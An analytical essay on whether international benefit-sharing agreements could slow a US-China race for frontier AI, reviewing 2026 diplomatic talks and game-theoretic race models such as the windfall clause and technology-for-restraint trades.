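# International benefit-sharing agreements as a way to slow the race for frontier AI

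## What benefit sharing means and why it might slow an AI race

A benefit-sharing agreement is a commitment, made in advance, to give others part of the gains from a technology or resource. States have made such agreements about influenza viruses, plant genes and civilian nuclear power. Researchers, AI companies and a United Nations advisory body have since called for something similar for artificial intelligence. Most of these calls are about spreading wealth, but some are based on the hope that countries and companies sure of a share would feel less pressure to build the most powerful systems first.

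Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building the next ones. Because the most capable systems keep changing, any promise about frontier AI needs a rule for deciding which systems it covers, and governments do not yet have one. Before the first AI talks between China and the Trump administration, the consultant Paul Triolo expected the two sides to try to agree on basic terms, such as the definition of a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

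The racing incentive is what an actor expects to gain by moving faster or less carefully because a rival might get there first. Suppose a laboratory would like three more months to test a new system. Without a rival, the delay costs it three months of revenue. If a rival could release first and keep the market, or give its government a lasting military advantage, the laboratory might lose everything it was working for. The difference between those two losses is the racing incentive, which researchers try to quantify with formal race models. It affects both the leader, who fears being overtaken, and the follower, who fears that the leader will soon be out of reach.

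Restraint is a promise not to develop or deploy certain AI systems, or to do so only more slowly or under conditions. A country that falls behind because it cannot buy enough chips is not exercising restraint, since it has promised nothing and will speed up as soon as it gets them.

The usual definition of AI benefit sharing is broad. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis's summary of a longer report from the research organisation GovAI, uses the term for efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic or wider social benefits. A country might share computing power and expertise, access to finished systems, or money. This definition includes free training courses and unconditional gifts. An agreement meant to slow a race must also change what the racers themselves expect to win or lose.

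### Three motives, one of them about the race

Clare and colleagues found three motives behind the calls for sharing, one of which is economic development. AI could raise productivity and improve healthcare, education and farming, but poorer countries may wait a long time for these gains unless someone works to bring them. Governments seem to care about this more than other groups. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes the consultations before one of the AI meetings of summer 2026, which drew over 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

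China's largest recent pledges fit the development motive. At the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes over five years (Xi 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). He also promised AI cooperation centres with six groups of states, including the African Union and the Arab League, and said China would enable 30 countries to use its AI weather-warning system. These are definite commitments, but they go to countries that are not racing China, Xi asked for no restraint in return, and they do not change what a Chinese or American laboratory stands to gain by finishing first.

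Another motive for sharing is technological self-determination. A few rich countries and China do most of the world's AI development, and other countries worry about depending on foreign systems they have little influence over. Sharing for this purpose would help more of them build their own AI. That may be good, but it does not slow anybody down, and if it worked very well it would add competitors.

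Only the geopolitical motive for benefit sharing is about slowing the race, and only in part. Clare and colleagues list four goals under it. One is to temper risky competition by making "losing" seem less harmful, which is the main argument that sharing could slow the race. A state might also make access to AI conditional on common safety standards, which can support that argument. It might share defensive tools, such as those that strengthen cybersecurity or detect new pandemics, which would limit some of the damage from a race without much affecting its speed. The remaining goal, to strengthen partnerships and counter an adversary's influence in emerging markets, could easily make the race worse. If the United States subsidises its AI abroad to take customers from China, each side has more to lose by coming second.

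Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, expect competition for influence to dominate AI benefit sharing. They compare it to foreign aid as a form of soft-power rivalry, in which poorer countries must choose between American and Chinese suppliers and the two leaders end up stronger. Earlier benefit-sharing efforts in global health and outer space, they note, rarely reduced imbalances of power. Their complaint concerns fairness rather than the speed of AI development, but it also warns anyone judging a proposed agreement that a programme its sponsors call sharing may be a way to compete in the race.

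### Four ways sharing could slow a race

Benefit sharing could slow an AI race most directly by narrowing the gap between winning and losing. Two salespeople competing for a single bonus may be tempted to mislead customers. If they agree beforehand to split the bonus, whoever wins it, most of that temptation goes away. They may also work less hard, which is roughly the aim in the case of AI. Neither has to promise to behave differently, because the effort falls when there is less to gain by winning. But the winner will hold the whole bonus and have to hand over half, so the agreement affects the contest only if the eventual loser believes throughout that this will happen. AI adds a further problem, since part of what the winner gains may be military power, which is much harder to split than a bonus.

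Countries can also share benefits in exchange for a promise of restraint, much as a homeowner might pay a neighbour a yearly sum not to build an extension that would block the light. The country sharing the benefits has to be able to see whether the other has started training a new model, and to stop sharing if it has. But a laboratory can hide training far more easily than a neighbour can hide an extension. Such deals also give countries that never meant to build frontier AI a reason to start preparing to, so that they will be offered benefits for holding back.

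Some actors race because they fear domination, and money may not do much to ease that fear. If one resident in a block of flats owns the only generator, the others may each buy their own, at great expense, so that they aren't at that resident's mercy in a power cut. A firm right to plug in would remove most of their reason to buy, but a right that the owner could withdraw during a quarrel would leave them as dependent as before. Clare and colleagues warn that some AI sharing arrangements could likewise create dependencies that frontier states then use to influence the recipients. Pakistan voiced this fear at the UN Security Council in September 2026, when it warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg (2026), who reports the remark in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reads it as a thinly veiled attack on American export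 controls on advanced chips, or on safety rules that would favour a few top models over open-source ones.

The last way benefit sharing might slow a race is by giving states behind the frontier a reason to defend safety rules. If they receive AI benefits on condition that everyone keeps certain rules, they have something to lose if those rules collapse, and a state that breaks them could face objections from many countries instead of one. Such states may have no frontier laboratory, but they host data centres, sell equipment and buy AI services, so their cooperation can make a rule much harder to evade. It is uncertain whether they would give up trade with a powerful state that broke the rules.

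These effects can work against each other. A share of the profits narrows the gap between winning and losing, but it may not reassure a government that fears for its security. Sharing the technology would reassure that government more, but would also help it race. Clare and colleagues list this as a danger because wider access to advanced systems and the means of building them could intensify the competitive pressures that make development less safe.

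### The calls for a slower pace and the US-China talks

The question became practical in the autumn of 2026, when the leaders of the main AI companies began asking for a slower pace at the frontier. On 12 September the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk then backed his call for a slower pace.

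On 23 September, Amodei and Altman raised the matter at the Security Council. Amodei proposed starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then adding systems for governments to verify each other's commitments, and later a global alert system. Altman asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents. None of the steps Amodei listed involves sharing the gains from AI.

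In May 2026, President Trump and President Xi agreed to open new talks on AI. The United States and China had held such talks once before, in Geneva in May 2024, where the United States spoke of harnessing AI's benefits for both developing and developed countries, according to its statement archived by The American Presidency Project. During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two presidents set up a regular dialogue on AI, which the American side calls "super intelligence", and a channel for the governments to contact each other about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was not clear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel.

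The official texts present the benefits of AI as a subject for discussion, and their wording does not suggest a first step towards sharing them. In China's list of results, published by Xinhua as *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the two sides agree "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI". The American counterpart is The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and its passage on the dialogue, as quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), is almost identical. The Chinese list is specific on other matters, including a reciprocal tariff reduction worth 30 billion dollars and the lease of two giant pandas to the Atlanta zoo, but it contains no AI-related transfer of any kind.

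The leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, did not produce one either. In China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asked for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The account uses the phrase "mutual benefit" only in a sentence about trade. Trump told NBC that it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" and that he and Xi had not gone into what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. That would be a form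 of restraint, though Xinhua's account does not include it.

The United States moved in the other direction on advanced chips, the AI good that China most plainly wanted. Looser American controls on them had been among Xi's main requests in September, according to Roytburg. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened the controls, and the new limits also covered overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

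Trump's government also dislikes the kind of institution that a sharing agreement might need. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, welcomed the dialogue with China but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. China, by contrast, has founded a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. None of its 29 member countries is a major Western democracy, and its promoters present it to developing countries as a way to share AI.

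### Is there really a race?

Some evidence suggests that people overstate the race. Altman told the Security Council that OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again, and Roytburg observes that this undercuts the industry's usual argument that companies cannot escape the race. Xi said in Washington that China and the United States compete in AI but have even more reasons to cooperate, according to Xinhua's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026). Bessent said that China is "probably many years behind" in building its own chips. If so, the United States has time for some caution. Losing the race may also do less harm than talk of a race implies. Clare and colleagues point out that AI may spread widely through markets alone, and that users in over 150 countries have already downloaded open-source models hundreds of millions of times. If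 most of the benefits would arrive anyway, a sharing agreement would add little for its cost.

Both governments nonetheless talk about competition, and the American government acts on it. Trump has said that beating China is the main thing that matters in the AI race. Bessent argues that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The American government tightened chip controls three days before a friendly summit, knowing that China wanted them loosened, so it presumably means what it says about staying ahead.

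That conduct is better evidence than the speeches, and it points to a real race between the two states, whether or not the companies are racing. Altman's remark shows that a company can choose to slow down for a time, but not what it would do once a rival had pulled ahead, and it offers little evidence about governments. The incentive to race also depends on what each side believes about the other, so a laboratory that wrongly thinks its rival is close behind will hurry just as much as one that is right. When the belief is mistaken, reliable information about the rival's progress might slow the race more than a share of the profits would, and it would cost far less.

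## Working out how large a share would remove the reason to race

Anyone drafting an agreement to narrow the gap between winning and losing needs some idea of how much the winner would have to give up. Simple mathematical models of a race put the share anywhere from under a tenth of the prize to more than nine-tenths, depending mainly on how dangerous the technology is and who receives the money. Other models suggest that rivals might slow down without any sharing. None of these figures is a forecast, because nobody can measure how much one laboratory would hate to see another win, but they do show which facts matter and roughly how much.

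### How a close rival lowers safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) introduced the model that several later papers extend. In it, several teams race to build transformative AI, which gives the first team to build it a lasting advantage. Each team has a capability, meaning how fast it could go without precautions, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its system works as intended. If the system fails, the disaster wipes out the gains for everyone.

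A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't mind which team wins safely, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows how capable the other is, the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 0.8. If the leader chose full safety, the follower could choose a safety just under 0.8, finish first and expect a payoff of almost 0.8. Coming second would give it only 0.2. So the follower cuts its precautions, the leader cuts its own to stay ahead, and both keep cutting until the leader's safety is down to 0.25. To overtake at that point, the follower would have to go below 0.05, which makes overtaking worth 0.05. Staying behind is worth 0.2 × 0.25, which is also 0.05, so the follower has no more reason to cut. In general:

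winner's safety = lead / enmity

If the lead is at least as large as the enmity, the winner can take full safety precautions. In the example, the leader wins, but with a three-in-four chance of disaster.

A race therefore becomes safer if the lead grows or the enmity shrinks. Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technology among the ways to reduce enmity, along with building trust and merging projects. But sharing technology also shortens the lead. If it cut enmity from 0.8 to 0.6 and the lead from 0.2 to 0.1, the winner's safety would fall from 0.25 to 0.17. Sharing money avoids that problem, as long as the rival doesn't spend it on catching up.

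### Pledging part of the winnings

A windfall clause is a developer's pledge to give away a set share of any extremely large profits from AI. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) proposed it for four reasons: to support people who lose their jobs, to limit inequality, to keep societies stable and to strengthen the norm of developing AI for the common good. They did not list slowing a race as a reason, although they remark that spreading the money across borders could reduce hostile competition between countries for AI's benefits.

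*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a pledge to the race model. In it, p is the share of the prize that the winner gives away, and d, the "donation enmity", measures how much a team dislikes the money going to the chosen causes. At d = 0, a team likes this as much as having the money, and at d = 1, it likes it no better than a disaster.

If the race ends safely, the winner keeps 1 − p and values the donation at p(1 − d), which together make 1 − pd. The loser values what the winner keeps at (1 − p)(1 − e) and values the donation at p(1 − d), just as the winner does. The donation is therefore the same on both sides, and the gap between winning and losing is (1 − p)e. A team deciding whether to cut its precautions compares this gap with what a safe win is worth, 1 − pd. The enmity that drives the race is then no longer e but:

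e(1 − p) / (1 − pd)

The winner's safety is the lead divided by this smaller number. The results below are for a lead of 0.2, enmity of 0.8 and donation enmity of 0.2.

| Share pledged (p) | Enmity driving the race | Winner's safety | Expected value to leader | Expected value to follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0.10 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
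| 0.79 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.67 |

Giving away half the prize achieves only about a quarter of the possible improvement in safety. Safety improves slowly at first and then quickly as the share grows, so negotiators who settle on a modest share may gain almost no safety. Full safety requires a pledge of about 79% of the prize. Even the leader is much better off at that level, because without the pledge it would probably have lost the whole prize to a disaster.

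The rates that O'Keefe and colleagues suggested are far lower. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of gross world product, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on those between 1% and 10%, and 50% above that. In their example, a company that earns $5 trillion in a world economy of $268 trillion owes about $488 billion, or about 10% of its profits. In the race above, a 10% pledge raises safety from 0.25 to 0.27. Even a company whose profits equaled gross world product would owe only about 47%. O'Keefe and colleagues chose the rates so that companies would sign and would still want to earn more, which is reasonable for a charitable pledge. A clause meant to slow a race would need much higher rates.

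A leader whose lead is already larger than the enmity would have no reason to sign, because it can be fully safe without a pledge. A leader would also gain nothing if the pledge went to causes that both teams disliked as much as a rival's victory (d = 0.8). Full safety would then take a pledge of 94%, and the leader would end up with an expected 0.25, the same as before. Bova and colleagues find that companies generally have more reason to join when the race is more dangerous. They also assume that the clause takes effect only once every competitor has signed.

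They also assume that the winner can divide the prize. If half of the prize is military or political power that the winner cannot hand over, giving away all the rest would reach only the third row of the table, where safety is 0.45.

The most doubtful assumption is that the winner will pay. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about loopholes and outright evasion, and Bova and colleagues add that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt the courts. Doubt about payment lowers safety well before anyone defaults. If both racing teams put the chance of payment at 90%, the 79% pledge gives a safety of 0.74 instead of 1, and at 50%, it gives 0.38. Bova and colleagues call an early pledge credible, but they show only that companies rarely gain by withdrawing while the race is still on, not that a winner would pay once it has the money.

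### Why a shared disaster may deter nobody

It seems natural that a large enough danger would slow both sides down without any payment. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues in the latest version, from May 2026, that it might not. Two sides each have a system that they could deploy. The first to do so pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and yields a prize worth V, of which the follower receives a share S. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each side D. The expected payoffs are:

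- Deploying first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Coming second: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a side compares them, however large D is. That side will want to deploy first whenever the prize is worth more than I / ((1 − 2S)π).

If I = 1, π = 0.9, D = 10, the prize is worth 1.5 and the follower gets nothing, the expected payoff is −0.65 for deploying first and −1 for coming second. Each side therefore hurries to deploy, even though it expects a loss. Tan calls the range of prizes where this happens the "suicide region". The region grows with D because greater danger makes deployment a worse idea without making either side less willing to deploy.

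A share for the follower raises the value at which racing to deploy becomes worthwhile. Tan calculates the share that raises it to the point where the two sides together would expect to gain from deployment:

S* = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D)

With I = 1 and π = 0.9, the critical share is 0.08 if D is 1, 0.33 if D is 10 and 0.48 if D is 100. It approaches one half as D grows but never reaches it, because with an equal split the first to deploy bears the cost and gets nothing extra. An agreement that fixes one percentage for all systems would therefore set the share too high for mild dangers or too low for severe ones. Tan would rather set it too high, because the loss from delay is finite and the loss from ruin may not be.

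The danger cancels out only because Tan assumes that if one side waits, its rival will immediately deploy an equally risky system. If waiting meant that nobody deployed for another year while safety research continued, the danger would again matter to each side's decision. Tan defends the assumption by saying the model describes a race already under way, in which each side takes its rival's acceleration for granted. That may describe the last weeks before a breakthrough better than the years before it.

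Tan also considers a side that thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, in which case the danger returns to the calculation as a reason to hurry. Suppose a laboratory puts the chance that its own system is safe at 0.9 and its rival's at 0.8, with D still at 10. Deploying first avoids an expected loss of 1, which covers the whole cost of deploying, so the laboratory would want to be first even if the prize were worth almost nothing. Even an equal split of the profits would not change its mind. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by Amodei, Altman and Musk. If they mean it, slowing them would take good evidence about a rival's safety rather than money.

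Tan also proposes liability, either instead of sharing or alongside it. Before deploying, a developer would post a deposit that it would lose if it went ahead without an independent safety certificate. Only the first to deploy bears this cost, so it doesn't cancel out. Fully correcting the incentive would take a deposit of 2D, which Tan admits nobody could post against global ruin. A smaller deposit would still help, but a developer might accept losing it to gain dominance, so Tan recommends combining liability with sharing.

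### Who has to receive the share

Tan's critical share of one third can't be compared directly with the 79% from the windfall model, because they are different kinds of share. Tan's S is money or market share that the rival itself receives. The pledge in Bova and colleagues' model can go to any cause, and it slows the race more if the loser values that cause highly. Tan suggests delivering S through a windfall clause, but the clause that O'Keefe and colleagues designed would benefit humanity broadly, so only part of the money would reach the rival.

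A payment to the rival narrows the gap between winning and losing by twice the amount paid, because it lowers the value of winning and raises the value of losing. If the winner instead gives the money to a cause that both sides value equally, the gap shrinks only by the amount given. In Tan's model, (1 − 2S) then becomes (1 − S), so the share has to be twice as large for the same effect. The windfall model allows the same comparison if each side values money in its rival's hands at 0.2, as an enmity of 0.8 implies.

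| Who receives the share | Share for full safety, Bova and colleagues' model | Share for the same delay, Tan's model (D = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| The rival | 42% | 33% |
| A cause both sides value highly (d = 0.2) | 79% | 67% |
| A cause both sides value little (d = 0.8) | 94% | 67% |
| A cause neither side values at all (d = 1) | No share is enough | 67% |

The last row shows a real disagreement between the models. In the windfall model, a donation that nobody values makes winning and losing worse in the same proportion, so each team cuts its precautions as before. In Tan's model, the first to deploy also pays a fixed cost, which a smaller prize may no longer cover.

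A fund for countries outside the race would slow the United States and China only if both governments cared about the recipients, or if the fund took so much from the winner that winning was hardly worth the expense. Xi's offer of training places to developing countries does not meet either condition to any meaningful extent. A fund could still win support for safety rules, but its designers should discount it when they estimate how far the incentive to race has fallen.

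Paying the rival directly takes a smaller share than funding a cause both sides like, but the leader may prefer to fund the cause. In the windfall example, the leader's expected payoff is 0.67 if it pays 42% to a rival it dislikes and 0.84 if it gives 79% to a cause it likes. The follower also does better with the cause, getting 0.67 instead of 0.53. The best cause would be one that both sides want badly and can both use, such as research on cancer or AI safety. It is doubtful that two hostile governments would value any cause that highly, and if they value it less, direct payment soon becomes the better deal for both.

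### Whether any share is necessary

Rivals who fear disaster enough may hold back without being paid. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They think the assumptions that make a race look necessary, such as a decisive military advantage for the winner, also make it too dangerous to be worth running.

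Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) show when each description is right in a RAND report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Two countries each choose between a normal and an accelerated pace. The first to succeed gets A and the second gets B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the extra danger. At equal speed, each has an even chance of finishing first, but a country that keeps to the normal pace while the other accelerates has a smaller chance, x. Accelerating while the other country keeps to the normal pace therefore brings an expected gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B), before subtracting c. If that gain is more than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less, it is stable for both to keep to the normal pace, but also for both to accelerate.

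Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, so the gain from accelerating is 2. If the countries rate the danger at 3, they need trust and a way to check on each other, but no sharing. If they rate it at 1, each will accelerate. An agreement that moves slightly more than 2 of the winner's 10 to the loser would bring the gain below 1 and make mutual caution stable, and this is a much easier demand than four-fifths of the prize.

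The danger matters in this model because two cautious countries avoid it completely, whereas in Tan's model somebody is always about to deploy. The share needed therefore depends heavily on whether each side believes the other would hold back. Abraham and colleagues add that in a longer race, where countries also earn money from ordinary progress along the way, cooperation is easier while the breakthrough still seems unlikely to come soon. That favors making the agreement early, but it also means that a share that was large enough at the start may be too small near the end. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that adding cumulative risks to a race model could create conditions for cooperation.

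*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much two states would have to fear losing control of a superintelligence before a moratorium served their own interests. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none, and it expresses the harm from a catastrophe as a multiple of the value of a safe win. If the states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about the technology, a mutual pause is stable when each state puts that multiple above about 1.6. For a state to pause while its rival races, the multiple would have to be about 8.9. If the winner's advantage is 30% smaller, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Even in this model, sharing could therefore make a pause easier by reducing the winner's advantage.

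The follower is harder to persuade. If one state is ahead by 0.1 on the same scale, it will join a mutual pause once it rates the harm from a catastrophe at 0.4, but the follower will join only at 2.8. Between those levels, the leader would stop but the follower would carry on, hoping to overtake. Roussel and colleagues treat the state as a single actor that makes one choice, and they took the 15% figure from surveys of researchers whose answers varied widely. At a 5% risk, the first threshold rises from 1.6 to 2.9.

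They suggest that governments are coming to fear AI more, citing expert statements, opinion polls, safety summits and the founding of national safety institutes. This is weak evidence for a moratorium, because a government can found an institute without believing that a catastrophe would outweigh victory. The tighter American chip controls are evidence against one.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a response to Amodei's September 2026 call for a slower pace, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking companies would keep to a safe speed without a government forcing them to. In their model, each company can change its speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and whenever the more advanced company gets ahead of it, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, the companies race. If it is high, they can keep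 pace with safety research, and constant racing is no longer stable. At intermediate risk, either pattern can last, and the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do.

When risk is in the middle range, a share of the profits could help by making a company less afraid of being the only one to slow down. A share would do little when risk is low, because two evenly matched companies then earn more if both race than if both slow down, so they would race even if they pooled every dollar. They count only their own lost profits, not the harm to everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, but governments have more to lose than profits and may be more cautious.

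Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. A company that hides its newest systems can race for a while before its rival notices, and it keeps the lead it has built even if the rival then starts racing too. With the growth rates from one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations, and a constant risk whenever capabilities are ahead of safety, companies can keep a safe pace only if systems stay hidden for less than about 0.09 units of time when the risk is 0.6 per unit, or about 0.61 units when it is 0.9. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators, such as METR, inside the companies to report on systems before release.

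Armstrong and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about information. In their model, a team that learns of a close rival takes more risks. With two teams, enmity of 0.8 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 0.8, the risk of disaster is one half if nobody knows how capable anyone is and two thirds if everybody does. But their teams choose a level of safety only once, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's companies can speed up when a rival does, and fear of that response keeps them both slow. Real laboratories can change speed, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is probably the better guide for most of the race. Near the end, when there may be no time left to respond, a laboratory that learns a rival is close could still speed up.

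## Testing whether leader and follower would both trade technology for restraint

Sharing the prize can slow a race only if both sides agree to it and neither gains by backing out later. The leader may refuse because it thinks it will win anyway, and the follower may refuse because it thinks it can still catch up. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) worked out when both would accept a different trade, in which the follower stops trying to build transformative AI and the leader shares other discoveries. Their real-world example was the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which promises civilian nuclear technology to states that give up nuclear weapons. They found that such a trade can hold without outside enforcement, but sometimes only when the follower is neither too close to the leader nor too far behind.

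### How the trade works

In the model, two states each hold a stock of AI discoveries, and the leader begins with at least one more than the follower. Each period has four steps:

1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs it 1.
2. A state that does research has a fixed chance of making one discovery. It also has a fixed chance of causing an accident that harms both states.
3. A discovery that goes beyond anything either state already knows may turn out to be transformative AI, in which case the race is over.
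4. If the race is not over, the state with more discoveries decides how many to give the other, if any.

An ordinary discovery brings in a fixed amount every period from then on. If only one state has it, that state gets the whole amount, and if both have it, each gets half. The first state to reach transformative AI gains a further sum every period, and the other loses a sum every period. Neither state knows in advance how many discoveries it will take to reach transformative AI. Technology that the leader passes on causes no new accidents, because the leader has already tested it.

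Without an agreement, both states do research, although a follower that is far enough behind may give up. Under the agreement, the follower does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the follower an older one, so the gap between them never changes. The leader is certain to reach transformative AI first, and the follower gets a growing stock of technology without having to develop it.

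If the leader ever makes a discovery and shares nothing, or the follower does any research, both go back to racing for good. Game theorists call this threat a grim trigger. It deters the leader because the technology the leader shares keeps the follower close enough to win. The agreement is therefore self-enforcing, meaning that either side would be worse off if it broke the agreement. Tan doubts that voluntary pauses can work, because they don't change either side's payoffs. This trade does change them, since a follower that cheats loses its supply of technology and a leader that cheats has to race the follower again.

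### Why the gap has to be the right size

In Stafford and Trager's main example, a state that does research has a 40% chance of a discovery each period, and one new discovery in ten is transformative AI. An ordinary discovery is worth 0.9 per period. The winner of the race gets a payoff of 1 per period, and the loser gets −4. Each state's research causes accidents that lower each side's payoff by an average of 0.25 per period. Payoffs in each period count for 5% less than those in the period before.

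Solving the model with these values gives the payoffs below, which exclude each side's past gains. The leader's payoffs are for the moment just after a discovery, when it must decide whether to share.

| Gap in discoveries | Follower keeps the deal | Follower races | Leader keeps the deal | Leader shares nothing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.4 | 1.7 | 35.3 | 32.2 | Follower defects |
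| 2 | −2.4 | −4.7 | 35.3 | 34.5 | Both cooperate |
| 3 | −2.4 | −8.2 | 35.3 | 35.8 | Leader defects |

At a gap of one, the follower has a good chance of overtaking the leader and would rather try. At a gap of three, the leader is so likely to win that it would rather keep its discoveries to itself. Both sides fear the race enough to avoid it only at a gap of two. Even then, the follower expects a loss but signs the agreement because racing would be worse.

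Higher stakes can make a deal easier. If the loss from losing the race is 1 per period instead of 4, the follower accepts the deal at any gap, but the leader never does. Even at a gap of one, the leader gets 36.5 from sharing nothing and 35.3 from keeping the deal. When it shares, the leader always gives up half the income from a discovery it could have kept to itself, which is worthwhile only to avoid a serious danger of being overtaken. High stakes are still dangerous. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead does more to decide the winner. The leader becomes willing to share because high stakes make a race without a deal more alarming.

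The value of ordinary discoveries has the opposite effect. The more they are worth, the more the leader gives up by sharing and the more the follower gives up by not doing its own research. With everything else in the main example unchanged, the model gives these results:

| Value of an ordinary discovery per period | Gaps at which both cooperate |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2 or more |
| 0.6 | 2 to 5 |
| 0.9 | 2 |
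| 1.1 | None |

When each discovery is worth less than about 0.33, a follower that is far enough behind gives up without any deal. At 1.1, the leader will share only at a gap of one and the follower will hold back only at a gap of two or more, so they never agree. The result at 1.1 is discouraging for AI because ordinary AI products already earn a great deal of money. Stafford and Trager give four conditions that together create a middle range of workable gaps: frequent discoveries, a moderate value for each, a small chance that any one of them is transformative AI, and high stakes. They established this partly by computation rather than by a general proof.

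### Technology or cash

Paying the follower to stay out of the race would be simpler than sharing technology, and it would not help a rival's engineers. But each discovery the leader made would then widen the gap and give it less reason to keep paying.

Suppose the follower would give up for good if it fell five discoveries behind. Once the gap reached five, the leader could stop paying without restarting the race. At a gap of four, the follower knows the payments are about to end, so it does better to race while it still has a chance. The leader expects this and stops paying at four, which gives the follower a reason to race at three. The same reasoning applies at each smaller gap, back to the start, so neither side signs. A single large upfront payment also fails, because the follower can take the money and keep racing.

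The number of payments a follower can expect depends on how often the leader makes discoveries. If the leader makes one in 40% of periods, a follower one step from the cut-off can expect only two or three more payments. At 2%, it can expect about fifty, which may be worth waiting for. Stafford and Trager therefore find that when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is still far off, offering technology works where cash fails. AI now meets the first condition, but it may not meet the second for long if the heads of the leading laboratories are right about how close the danger is.

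In other cases, both kinds of deal work, or only cash does. One likely reason cash can work where sharing technology fails is that a payment can be any size, whereas the leader in this model has to hand over a whole discovery each time. The follower also falls further behind while a cash deal lasts, so an unexpected event is less likely to tempt it back into the race.

Sharing the final prize can conflict with trading technology for restraint. Stafford and Trager do not combine the two, but the conflict follows from their equations. Suppose that in their main example the winner must pay the loser 1 per period. Losing is then less painful, so the follower will hold back even at a gap of one, but the leader will no longer share its technology at a gap of two. If the payment is 1.5, the leader will not share at any gap, because it no longer fears losing enough. Anyone drafting an agreement that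 does both should check that the promise to split the prize doesn't remove the leader's reason to share its technology.

### When one side cannot see the other

The main model assumes that each side sees everything the other does. Stafford and Trager drop this assumption for one side at a time.

In the first case, the follower can do research in secret. It cannot openly use what it finds until it is ready to leave the deal, and an accident would reveal the cheating. While it cheats, it still receives the leader's technology, so it never falls further behind than it was at the start. Under some parameter values the follower gains by cheating, and the leader, expecting this, never agrees to share. Under others the follower is better off complying, especially if transformative AI is many periods away or accidents are likely or very harmful. The follower already gets ordinary discoveries without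 paying for research, so secret research offers only a chance of winning the race, which may not justify the expense.

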